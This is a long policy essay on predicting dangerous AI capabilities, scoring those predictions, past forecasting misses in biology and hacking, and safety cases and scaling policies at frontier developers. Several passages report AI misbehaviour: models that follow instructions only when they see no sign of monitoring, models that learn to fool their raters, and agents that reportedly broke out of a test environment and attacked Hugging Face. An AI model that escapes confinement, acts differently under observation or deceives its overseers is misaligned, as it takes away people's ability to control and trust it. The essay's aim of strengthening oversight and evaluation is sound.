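The doubling time can change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought most of it came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. METR's estimate was higher than one Anthropic had published, partly because it included models not yet released. Outsiders could not have included those models without Anthropic's data. Anthropic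 removed from the public report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers can't fully check the conclusion.

### Estimating rare behaviour

A developer can test a model only a limited number of times, while the public may use it billions of times. Suppose a model gives useful instructions for making a poison once in 100,000 requests. A test of 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of producing those instructions. Over a million requests, the model is almost certain to give them at least once.

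In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) show how to estimate such risks from a small test. For each test question, they estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, even if it refuses nearly every time. They then measure how that probability grows among the riskiest questions and extend the pattern to a larger set of questions.

Suppose that, among 1,000 test questions, the probability of a harmful answer is 10^(−6) at the cut-off for the riskiest 1 in 100 and 10^(−4) at the cut-off for the riskiest 1 in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. In the pattern the researchers found, it shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of questions grows tenfold, so it should be about 2.7 for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and 1.8 for the riskiest 1 in 100,000. The worst question out of 100,000 would get a harmful answer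 about one time in 60, although no question in the test came close to that rate.

In one study, researchers used 900 questions to forecast the risk across 90,000. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are rough, but much more useful than a report that the model passed its test.

The method assumes that the public's questions resemble the test questions. The team's simulated attackers did not change tactics after each refusal, as a determined attacker will. The method also requires a model that can already answer questions, so it would help the imagined company with its report before release but not with its filing in March.

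### Asking experts

Each of these methods leaves some questions to judgement, such as whether a new training method will work or whether success on practice networks carries over to real ones. Structured expert judgement is a set of procedures for answering such questions more carefully than people would in a meeting. Typically, several experts separately write down probabilities and reasons, read one another's reasons, and revise their probabilities. An organiser then combines the results, for example by taking the median. Some versions first test the experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well.

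In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, employees estimated that its latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. According to Infobae, METR treated this as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

A careful procedure cannot supply knowledge that nobody has, so a filing should include the range of the experts' estimates as well as the median. At least some of the experts should come from outside the company, because its employees have probably read the same papers and may own its shares.

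### A worked prediction

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, the imagined company's best model has an 80% horizon of 3 hours on hacking tasks. The company has decided that 40 hours would be dangerous, since a model at that level could reliably do a week of a skilled hacker's work. The horizon must double log2(40/3) ≈ 3.7 times to reach 40 hours. That would take about 15 months (until the end of May 2028) if it doubles every four months, or about 26 months (until early May 2029) if it doubles every seven. At these rates, the model due in September 2027 would reach only 6 to 10 hours.

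To turn these dates into a probability, the company must estimate how likely each pace is. Its experts think there is a 20% chance that the horizon will double every four months or faster, so the company reports a 20% chance of crossing the threshold by June 1, 2028.

Officials can later grade this 20% forecast with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. If the company crosses the threshold in time, it scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. A rival that started from the same 3 hours but expected AI to speed up its research might have filed 70%, and would score 0.09 if it also crossed in time. If neither does, the first company scores 0.04 and the rival 0.49.

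The scoring rule rewards honesty on average. Lower scores are better, and a company that believes an event has a 70% chance of happening can expect a score of 0.21 if it files 70% and 0.46 if it files 20%. But the reward for honesty is tiny when an event is unlikely, as many of the worst ones are. A company that believes the chance is 10% can expect 0.09 if it files 10% and 0.10 if it files zero. That difference of 0.01 will not keep a company honest if filing a higher number might lead to an inspection. Officials would have to look at many predictions together and pay special attention to events that a developer had called nearly impossible.

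For any of this to work, the filing has to be specific:

| Part of the prediction | The imagined company's entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | Breaking into company networks without human help |
| Test | A fixed set of hacking tasks, timed with human experts and kept out of the training data |
| Threshold | An 80% horizon of 40 hours |
| Date | By June 1, 2028, for any model the company has trained, released or not |
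| Probability | 20% |
| Assumed tools and safeguards | Command line and standard hacking software; one attempt per task; refusals switched off |
| What triggers a revision | A new training method, twice the planned compute, or a horizon above 9 hours by September 1, 2027 |

The entry on tools can decide the result. On one software test, Pimpale and colleagues got a score of about 33% from a model with a simple set of tools, while the best public set-up for the same model reached 62%. The number of attempts also matters, because a hacker who fails can usually try again. Unless the entry also specifies whether safeguards are on, a company could meet its forecast by making the model refuse tasks it can still do.

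Officials can use the last entry to see when the old number no longer holds. If the horizon reached nine hours by September, it would be doubling faster than every four months. If a company had assumed a doubling time of seven months and its progress then became twice as fast, the 26 months would shrink to about 13. Applying METR's range for Anthropic to the same company would give 9 to 20 months.

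By contrast, officials could not score a filing that said the next model "may have cyber capabilities", because no later event could show it to be wrong. Almost any model that can write code has some cyber capabilities, and "may" covers a 1% chance as well as a 90% one. Officials also could not tell from the filing whether to warn hospitals this year or do nothing. The company's first imagined filing predicted a 70% chance that the model would find and exploit an unknown flaw in widely used server software. Even that prediction would need a list of eligible software, a limit on attempts and a named test before anyone could tell whether it had come true.

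Predictions that change what the company does need one more rule. Suppose the company files a 70% chance that a model will cross the threshold, becomes alarmed and cancels the training run. The model never crosses the threshold, so the forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.49 even though it was useful. The filing should therefore state that the prediction holds only if training goes ahead as planned, and officials should not score it otherwise.

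## How well past predictions of dangerous capabilities have held up

Few people have made public predictions about dangerous capabilities that anyone could check later. These predictions mostly concern biological weapons and hacking, and most of them were wrong. Models tended to pass difficult tests sooner than forecasters expected, and to give untrained people less help in a laboratory than forecasters expected.

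### Biology

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned a Senate subcommittee that AI could aid biological attacks. According to *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), his company had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to find out whether models could supply the specialised knowledge an attacker would not find in textbooks or on Google, and the models of the time could supply some of it, but unreliably. Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that within two to three years models could supply all of it if suitable safeguards were not put in place.

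He called this a straightforward extrapolation. Elsewhere in the testimony he measured progress by multiplying the number of chips used in training (growing two- to fivefold a year), the speed of each chip (doubling every one to two years) and the efficiency of training methods (doubling every year). Together these give growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 8,000 times over his two to three years. He did not show in the testimony how this growth would lead to skill at biology. He also named no test and gave no probability, so nobody can score the prediction. Because developers did add safeguards, the absence of an attack is weak evidence about whether he was right.

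His deadline fell between July 2025 and July 2026, but models had passed one relevant test even earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters estimated when models would reach certain abilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix failed laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

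A model that passes a written test may still be of little use to someone doing laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked through tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

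The trial's three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, and producing a virus commonly used in research. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

The models may still have helped. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that, even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, and they warn against treating the result as a worst case. Somebody with a year of biology training might get much more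 out of the same models.

The researchers had expected far more successes. They planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Before the results came in, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked 77 people to predict them, as Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. (Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.)

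| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest off, though these groups are small and the differences between them could be partly luck. The ranking also depends on which measure is used. The virologists' two figures imply that AI would make success about 1.3 times as likely, close to the researchers' pooled estimate, while the superforecasters' figures imply that it would make success twice as likely. The virologists seem to have badly misjudged how hard novices would find the work, but not necessarily how much AI would help.

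The trial suggests that two years after Amodei's prediction, models were not giving novices everything they needed. It does not cover the third year, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with newer models. The forecasters who saw the results expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one. They may now be making the opposite mistake and underestimating the models, since the first panel was also confident that progress would be slow.

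### Hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimates time horizons for hacking tasks, much as METR does for software tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every eight months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend implied.

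The institute stressed that its curve described past results and was not a prediction. That is fair, but the institute publishes the trend partly to help governments prepare, and preparing for next year requires assuming some rate of progress. Tasks get 2.8 times longer in a year if their length doubles every eight months, and 5.9 times longer if it doubles every 4.7 months.

A rough comparison gives some idea of the miss. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, could handle tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Getting from there to eight hours takes about 4.9 doublings, or nearly two years at 4.7 months each. By May 2026 Mythos Preview was solving every one of the six tasks in the collection that were longer than eight hours, on every attempt. (Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best hacker of its day, so this probably overstates the jump.)

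AISI had checked how far its estimate depended on any single model. Leaving one out gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The check tested only the choice of past models, not whether the pace might change. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, got a similar estimate of 5.7 months for the period since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

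The public also learned of the revision late. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, gave a doubling time of eight months for performance in some areas. The 4.7-month figure was an internal estimate that AISI disclosed in a May post, by which time new models had already exceeded that pace.

AISI did make one outright prediction. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. The prediction failed. It seems to have become public only afterwards, but Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, gave a similar account.

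On December 1, 2026, the institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two models had solved its Zero Energy cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

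AISI's wrong prediction is partly excusable because a mistake in the network's router let the models start from a better position than the designers intended, which made the test somewhat easier than AISI had planned. The test also had no human defenders and the models' safeguards were off, but AISI presumably knew this when it made its prediction. Those conditions matter more for what the result means outside the test. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

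### The warning about GPT-6 Astra

Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the Critical level of hacking ability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. On September 1, the company confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached it. By then, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

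The August statement was closer to a provisional test result than to a capability prediction. OpenAI had reached its conclusion only the night before, from tests over the previous few days on a model that already existed, so the public had no notice before the capability appeared. If the statement does count as a prediction, it came true and gave 25 days' notice of the designation.

OpenAI used the time to tighten security, pause some internal work with Astra and strengthen its safeguards before release. An outside agency could have done much less in that time. Under the Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule, OpenAI would have had until September 6, five days after the designation, to answer questions sent on August 7. AISI needed five months to build the test that Astra later solved.

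The warning was also hard to use because no later test could have shown "cannot rule out" to be wrong. The word "may" in a filing has the same flaw. An August 18 update, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might be Critical, again without giving a probability.

The warning was more useful as a forecast about other companies' models. AISI found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking. If that gap holds, an open-weight model with skills like Astra's could be released between January and April 2027, counting from the designation. The gap may be wider after a jump this large. Several months is enough time for a hospital to replace its oldest systems, or at least take them offline, and a report about one company's model would have given it a reason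 to start.

### How the errors compare

| Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023: models may supply all the missing knowledge for a biological attack by 2025–26 | Little measurable help to novices in mid-2025 | Too early for novices; otherwise unclear |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel: models match top virologists on a test after 2030 | April 2025 | At least five years too late |
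| Parry and colleagues' panel: 27% of novices with AI complete the core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | About five times too high |
| AISI: no model released in 2026 solves Zero Energy | Two models solve it by December | Too late, by an unknown margin |
| OpenAI, August 2026: Astra may be Critical | Designated 25 days later | None, but no probability to score |

Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and they are not a random sample, because a large miss gets more attention than a forecast that comes true. A plausible explanation for the pattern is that developers can quickly improve a model at anything with a clear right answer, including many hacking tasks. Better answers help less with laboratory work, which also depends on steady hands, recognising healthy cells by eye and knowing when the model is wrong. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful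 than any single model.

It is hard to tell whether developers predict better than outsiders. Amodei expected models to become much better at science within two to three years, and on the virology test he was much closer than the panel of experts. He also had access to private test results and a chip budget. But one executive's testimony is weak evidence, and his more alarming claim was too vague to compare with anyone else's.

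Officials would most like to know how accurate developers' internal forecasts have been. No developer appears to have published a dated series of its predictions about dangerous capabilities along with the results. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's programming scores, but programming is an ordinary skill, not a dangerous capability. Companies may be making excellent forecasts privately, or they may be as surprised as everyone else. A few years of compulsory filings would settle this, even if officials used them for nothing else.

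### Are predictions this poor still useful?

One could reasonably argue from this record that capability predictions are too unreliable to use in regulation. An official who trusted the 2025 panel would have expected models to take at least five more years to match virologists, but they took only months.

Defenders of forecasting can reply that officials need a range and regular revisions more than an exact date. Suppose the best model can handle one-hour hacking tasks, and officials want hospitals to be ready before models can handle 16-hour ones. That is four doublings away, which would take 32 months at AISI's November rate and about 19 months at its February rate. Results from newer models then suggested that even 19 months was too long. All of these estimates may have been wrong, but each revision shortened the timeline, and an official who set an earlier deadline each time would have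 been better prepared than one who had no estimate.

Some decisions also depend very little on when a dangerous capability arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They thought the risk would fall to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Nobody can verify those percentages, but screening DNA orders takes years to set up and is worth starting whether the capability arrives in 2027 or 2032.

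Even so, this reply works much better for preparations than for restrictions. If a law stopped a training run whenever the forecast chance of a dangerous capability passed 50%, an error like the laboratory panel's could stop the training of a harmless model, and an error like AISI's could allow the training of a dangerous one. Officials should wait for test results on the model itself before imposing such a restriction.

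Revisions also stop helping once the test is too easy. AISI's longest hacking task takes an expert 12 hours. Without a cap on how much text they could process, the models succeeded so often that the institute could no longer calculate a time horizon. A developer whose tests were that easy could truthfully report a perfect score in every filing while its models kept getting more dangerous.

A revised prediction has to come early enough for people to respond. Astra's 25 days were enough for OpenAI to change its security settings, but not for a government to build a new test or for thousands of organisations to repair their networks. A prediction filed before training, even one with a wide range, would have given them more time.

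## Showing that safety procedures keep risk acceptable

Whether a company should train a model depends on how dangerous the model is likely to be, what the company does to limit the danger, and how much danger the public should have to accept. The imagined company's March filing described a filter, fortnightly tests and a list of twelve people with access to the weights. The company put the chance of a mass-casualty attack with the model's help below 1 in 100,000, but did not explain how it got from those procedures to that number.

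### Affirmative safety

The number is the example limit for biological weapons in the affirmative-safety paper by Wasil and colleagues. Under their scheme, a regulator would list the catastrophes it worries about and set the highest acceptable probability for each. The paper suggests the same limit for a widespread loss of control over AI systems, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation.

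Some of these illustrative figures are odd. The limit for an unprecedented concentration of power is also 1 in 1,000, so a regulator who copied the list would accept a hundred times more risk of that than of a major cyber threat. A bigger problem is that the limits have no stated time period. If the cyber limit of 1 in 100,000 covers one year, ten years at that limit add up to a risk of about 1 in 10,000. The limits also appear to apply to each developer separately, so ten developers could together create ten times the risk.

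The main precedent cited is nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects reactor designers to show that damage to the core will happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. It also wants the risk of death from a reactor accident to stay below 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans already face, which is much stricter than a 0.1% chance of a fatal accident. The commission began using explicit probabilities after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, according to Ortega's *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025).

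AI developers are much less able to make such estimates. Reactor engineers can look up how often each pump and valve fails and calculate how often enough of them would fail together to cause an accident. 400 reactors also accumulate 10,000 years of operation in 25 years, so engineers would eventually discover a badly wrong estimate. Nobody has failure rates for the steps by which a stranger might misuse a model, and the model will be obsolete within a year or two, which leaves little time to discover a bad estimate.

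### What a developer could offer as evidence

The most familiar evidence is how a model behaves in tests. Besides attacking the model with hostile requests, a developer could run a "sandwiching" experiment, in which a novice trains the model by rating its answers. An expert then checks whether the model has learned the task or has only learned to give wrong answers that a novice would believe. If it has learned to fool the novice, the developer cannot rely on that training method to prevent deception.

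Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of safety if the model can detect the test, so Wasil and colleagues also want evidence from inside the model. For example, an examiner could give the developer 100 models that answer a set of questions identically, some of which follow instructions only when they detect signs of monitoring. The developer would have to identify those models from their internal workings alone.

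In 2024 the authors knew of no finding about models' internals that would meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety. Practice has advanced slightly since then. By August 2026 OpenAI was running detectors on its models' internal activity at every token and sending suspicious cases to automated investigators, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

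The most demanding evidence would be a mathematical proof that a system will stay within certain bounds. The paper found few such proofs for frontier models. If someone found a way to build powerful AI with such guarantees, the paper says governments might have to require that method above some level of capability, because it would probably be slower or more expensive than ordinary methods.

The paper also calls for evidence about the company itself, including how well it guards its weights, how seriously its staff take safety and how quickly it could respond to an emergency. Nuclear power again provides a method, in which international teams visit plants to watch people work, read documents, interview staff and review how managers made past decisions. A similar team at an AI company could find out whether managers seriously consider objections to a launch, which would have been useful in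 the scenario where executives overrode their doubtful scientists and published the weights. But no formula converts a good safety culture into a probability, so it is unclear how much this evidence could contribute to a figure like 1 in 100,000.

### How a safety case fits together

A safety case sets out in writing what all this evidence proves, which a regulator would otherwise have to work out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

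Safety cases spread through industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). Companies there had traditionally shown that they followed design rules, and critics argued that this gave them little reason to assess the safety of the whole system.

A safety case starts with an objective. It breaks the objective into claims that together imply it, gives evidence for each claim, and states the conditions under which the argument holds. The imagined company's objective might be this: for one year after release, the chance that somebody uses the model to kill at least 1,000 people with a biological weapon is below 1 in 100,000. (The sample objective in Buhl and colleagues' paper is a hundred times stricter, at 1 in 10 million a year for any event with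 that many deaths.)

The company's argument is that an attacker can get the model's help only by asking for it through the company's product or by running a stolen copy. It therefore makes three claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The filter stops people getting useful weapons advice | 300,000 automated requests; two months of attempts by hired specialists | Somebody publishes a way around the filter |
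| Staff notice and ban people who keep trying | Records of staged attempts | A staged attempt goes unnoticed for a week |
| Nobody outside the company can get the weights | A security test by an outside firm; the list of twelve people with access | A thirteenth person turns out to have access |

A reviewer has to check whether the claims are true and whether the objective follows from them. In this case it doesn't follow, because an employee might use an unfiltered version of the model inside the company, and none of the claims covers that.

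If its model were weaker, the company could have made the simpler argument that the model cannot give an attacker much help. Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument. They expected most early safety cases to rely on it, but they also expected it to stop working as models improved. A developer would then have to argue, as in the table, that its controls contain a dangerous ability. It might instead argue that the model can be trusted not to misuse the ability, or that other AI systems have verified that it won't. In 2024 none of these alternatives had well-established methods, and developers will need them just as mistakes become more harmful.

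Inability arguments have already become harder to make. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. In biology, a company might point to the poor results of AI-assisted novices in the 2025 laboratory trial, but that trial was too small to rule out that AI helped substantially.

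A safety case also needs an expiry date. In Buhl and colleagues' sample case, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better tools and prompts, and for further training that uses up to 10% of the original compute. Once the model exceeds those allowances, the developer has to write a new case.

### Safety cases in regulation

A disclosure law could require safety cases without letting officials block a model. Buhl and colleagues suggest this as an interim measure, since regulators would learn about current safety practice and get used to reviewing safety cases before deciding whether they needed stronger powers. By contrast, regulators of nuclear plants and railways in some countries must approve a safety case before they grant a licence.

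The main alternative is a list of specific rules, such as tests that every developer must run. Officials can check compliance fairly easily, but *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) warns that rules go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. It recommends starting with broad principles and close oversight, and moving toward rules as safety practices mature.

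Buhl and colleagues also think that safety cases suit frontier AI for now, because the technology changes fast, developers know more about it than officials do, and the few companies at the frontier can afford the work. But safety cases require officials who can tell a good argument from a bad one. Reviewers may approve a poor case because their assessment is partly a matter of opinion, and a regulator that never has to write its own rules may come to rely on the industry for expertise.

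Ortega, a researcher at Apollo Research, also proposes using safety cases to decide when a developer must report an incident. Before releasing a frontier model to the public, a developer would write a "national security case" arguing that the model poses no unacceptable threat to national security. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

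In his example, a developer claims that its model cannot meaningfully help a technically skilled person without security expertise to attack critical infrastructure. It then discovers that the model is guiding someone through an attack on an electricity substation. The developer must report this even if the attack doesn't cut off power. Under the imagined company's case, the company would also have to report a published way around the filter, even if nobody had been hurt.

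Ortega borrows this approach from nuclear power, where operators report failures that could have contributed to an accident. In 2024 an American operator reported that a plant's secondary containment had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. His definition also gives staff something concrete to check an event against, whereas under the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard they would have to judge during an emergency whether the event "could plausibly" lead to serious harm.

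Ortega acknowledges that the scheme gives developers an incentive to make fewer claims, because they would then have fewer incidents to report. He suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on at least some broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Almost any serious misuse would weaken such a broad claim.

He leaves open how strong the evidence must be before an event "weakens" a claim. If one successful trick against a competitor's filter counts as evidence against everyone's filter, the agency will receive far more reports than it can read.

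### Could tests support a figure of 1 in 100,000?

If the imagined company's filter fails on a fraction p of harmful requests, and each request is an independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. A tester who sees none can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The cut-off is where

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

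If 1,000 trials produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. Showing that it is probably below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, which is why the company ran that many. If the filter had failed once, the company would have needed about 474,000 trials to show the same thing.

Software can send 300,000 requests cheaply, but specialists trying to get past the filter by hand would need 50,000 hours to make that many attempts at ten minutes each. That is about a year's work for 25 people.

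The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300,000 requests are rewordings of 300 questions, they may provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials, and 300 trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of about 1%.

The calculation is much further off when an attacker chooses which requests to send. Suppose the filter misses anything written in a code that hardly anyone uses. The code never comes up in the company's tests, so the filter gets a perfect score. An attacker who finds it then gets an answer every time and can tell other people how to do the same. The company could run another million random trials without finding the problem. It would do better to pay specialists to look for weaknesses, but the formula does not apply to their work, because they don't choose requests at random.

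Even a correct failure rate per request would not be the number the regulator asked for. Suppose that people who want to make a weapon send the model 200,000 requests in a year. If the filter fails once in 100,000 requests, they get two useful answers on average and have an 86% chance of getting at least one. To keep the yearly chance of a useful answer below 1 in 100,000, the filter would have to fail less than once in 20 billion requests. Demonstrating that would take about 60 billion trials without a failure.

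Someone who gets a useful answer still has to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and avoid the police before they can carry out an attack. If one useful answer in 1,000 leads to an attack, two answers a year mean a yearly risk of about 1 in 500, which is 200 times the limit. If only one in a million does, the yearly risk is about 1 in 500,000, which is a fifth of the limit. The regulator could not run any acceptable experiment to find out which estimate is closer to the truth. The company's compliance would therefore depend much more on a guess about attackers than on its 300,000 trials.

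This is a serious objection to using a single probability as a pass mark, but thresholds can still be useful. Regulators in other industries often set two. They forbid an activity if its risk is above the higher threshold and ask for nothing more if it is below the lower one. In between, the company must take every reasonable precaution. Because these estimates are so rough, regulators would probably have to put many frontier models in the middle band. Officials would then mainly need to check whether the company has left out a precaution it could reasonably have taken, which they can do without knowing the true probability of an attack.

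Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use proxies for risk, such as capability thresholds, and later ones to measure risk more directly as methods improve.

### How developers argue that their risks are acceptable

Developers already write safety policies that partly serve this purpose. METR proposed such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve of them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable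 levels", much the same wording as in the 2024 reporting proposal.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The standard it recommends for the industry is a "strong argument" that a given danger is under control. For example, once a model can significantly help people with basic scientific training to make known types of biological or chemical weapon, its developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for its own models but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting. This would also make it hard to calculate a failure rate for its filters.

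Anthropic says it made the change because the public faces the combined risk from every developer. If a careful company paused while careless ones carried on, it argues, the careless ones would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that the model is safe, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and only while it believes it has a significant lead.

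Some people who had trusted the earlier commitment were angry. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *responsible scaling policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying, in almost every conversation on the subject, that the policy was an explicit commitment and that people should hold the company to it.

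Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, but it is also an argument against letting each company set its own standard, because a careful company would not have to pause alone if the same limit bound every developer. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

Under the current policy, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat it considers, the company gives its test results, describes its safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. It must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk, and describe noteworthy cases where its practice departed from the previous report. The chief executive and a designated "responsible scaling officer" decide whether the assessment is adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors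 already pose similar risks, the board and an oversight trust must also approve the report. The policy doesn't require the company to state a probability, although Anthropic's announcement in February described the reports as quantifying risk.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

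OpenAI's guidelines require the training team to explain how it discourages bad behaviour, confines the model and monitors it, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Someone outside the team then looks for holes in the argument and writes a "dissent report", which the team must answer. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically.

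By November OpenAI was using safety cases, and it described its other precautions in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of their confinement. The company had learned not to rely on confinement alone after its agents got out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

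Anthropic's policy sets no numerical limit on the risk of catastrophe, and Bu mentions none in OpenAI's guidelines. Both companies therefore still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI published a separate framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the laws that now require such documents.

### Is this only paperwork?

A company can write an impressive safety case without changing how it operates. It chooses the claims, produces most of the evidence and has its own executives approve the result. Critics say safety cases in other industries have given false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

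A safety document can mislead if it reports test scores without explaining how the tests were run. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests for dangerous capabilities had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning, so a model that failed might have passed with a little more help. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, but someone who saw only the scores would have had no reason to ask whether it had.

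The same episode also partly answers the charge. Anthropic found these shortcomings by comparing its practice with its own published standard. Without that standard, Anthropic would have had nothing to measure its practice against, and outsiders would have had nothing to ask about. Employees can also cite written commitments when a manager wants to cut corners.

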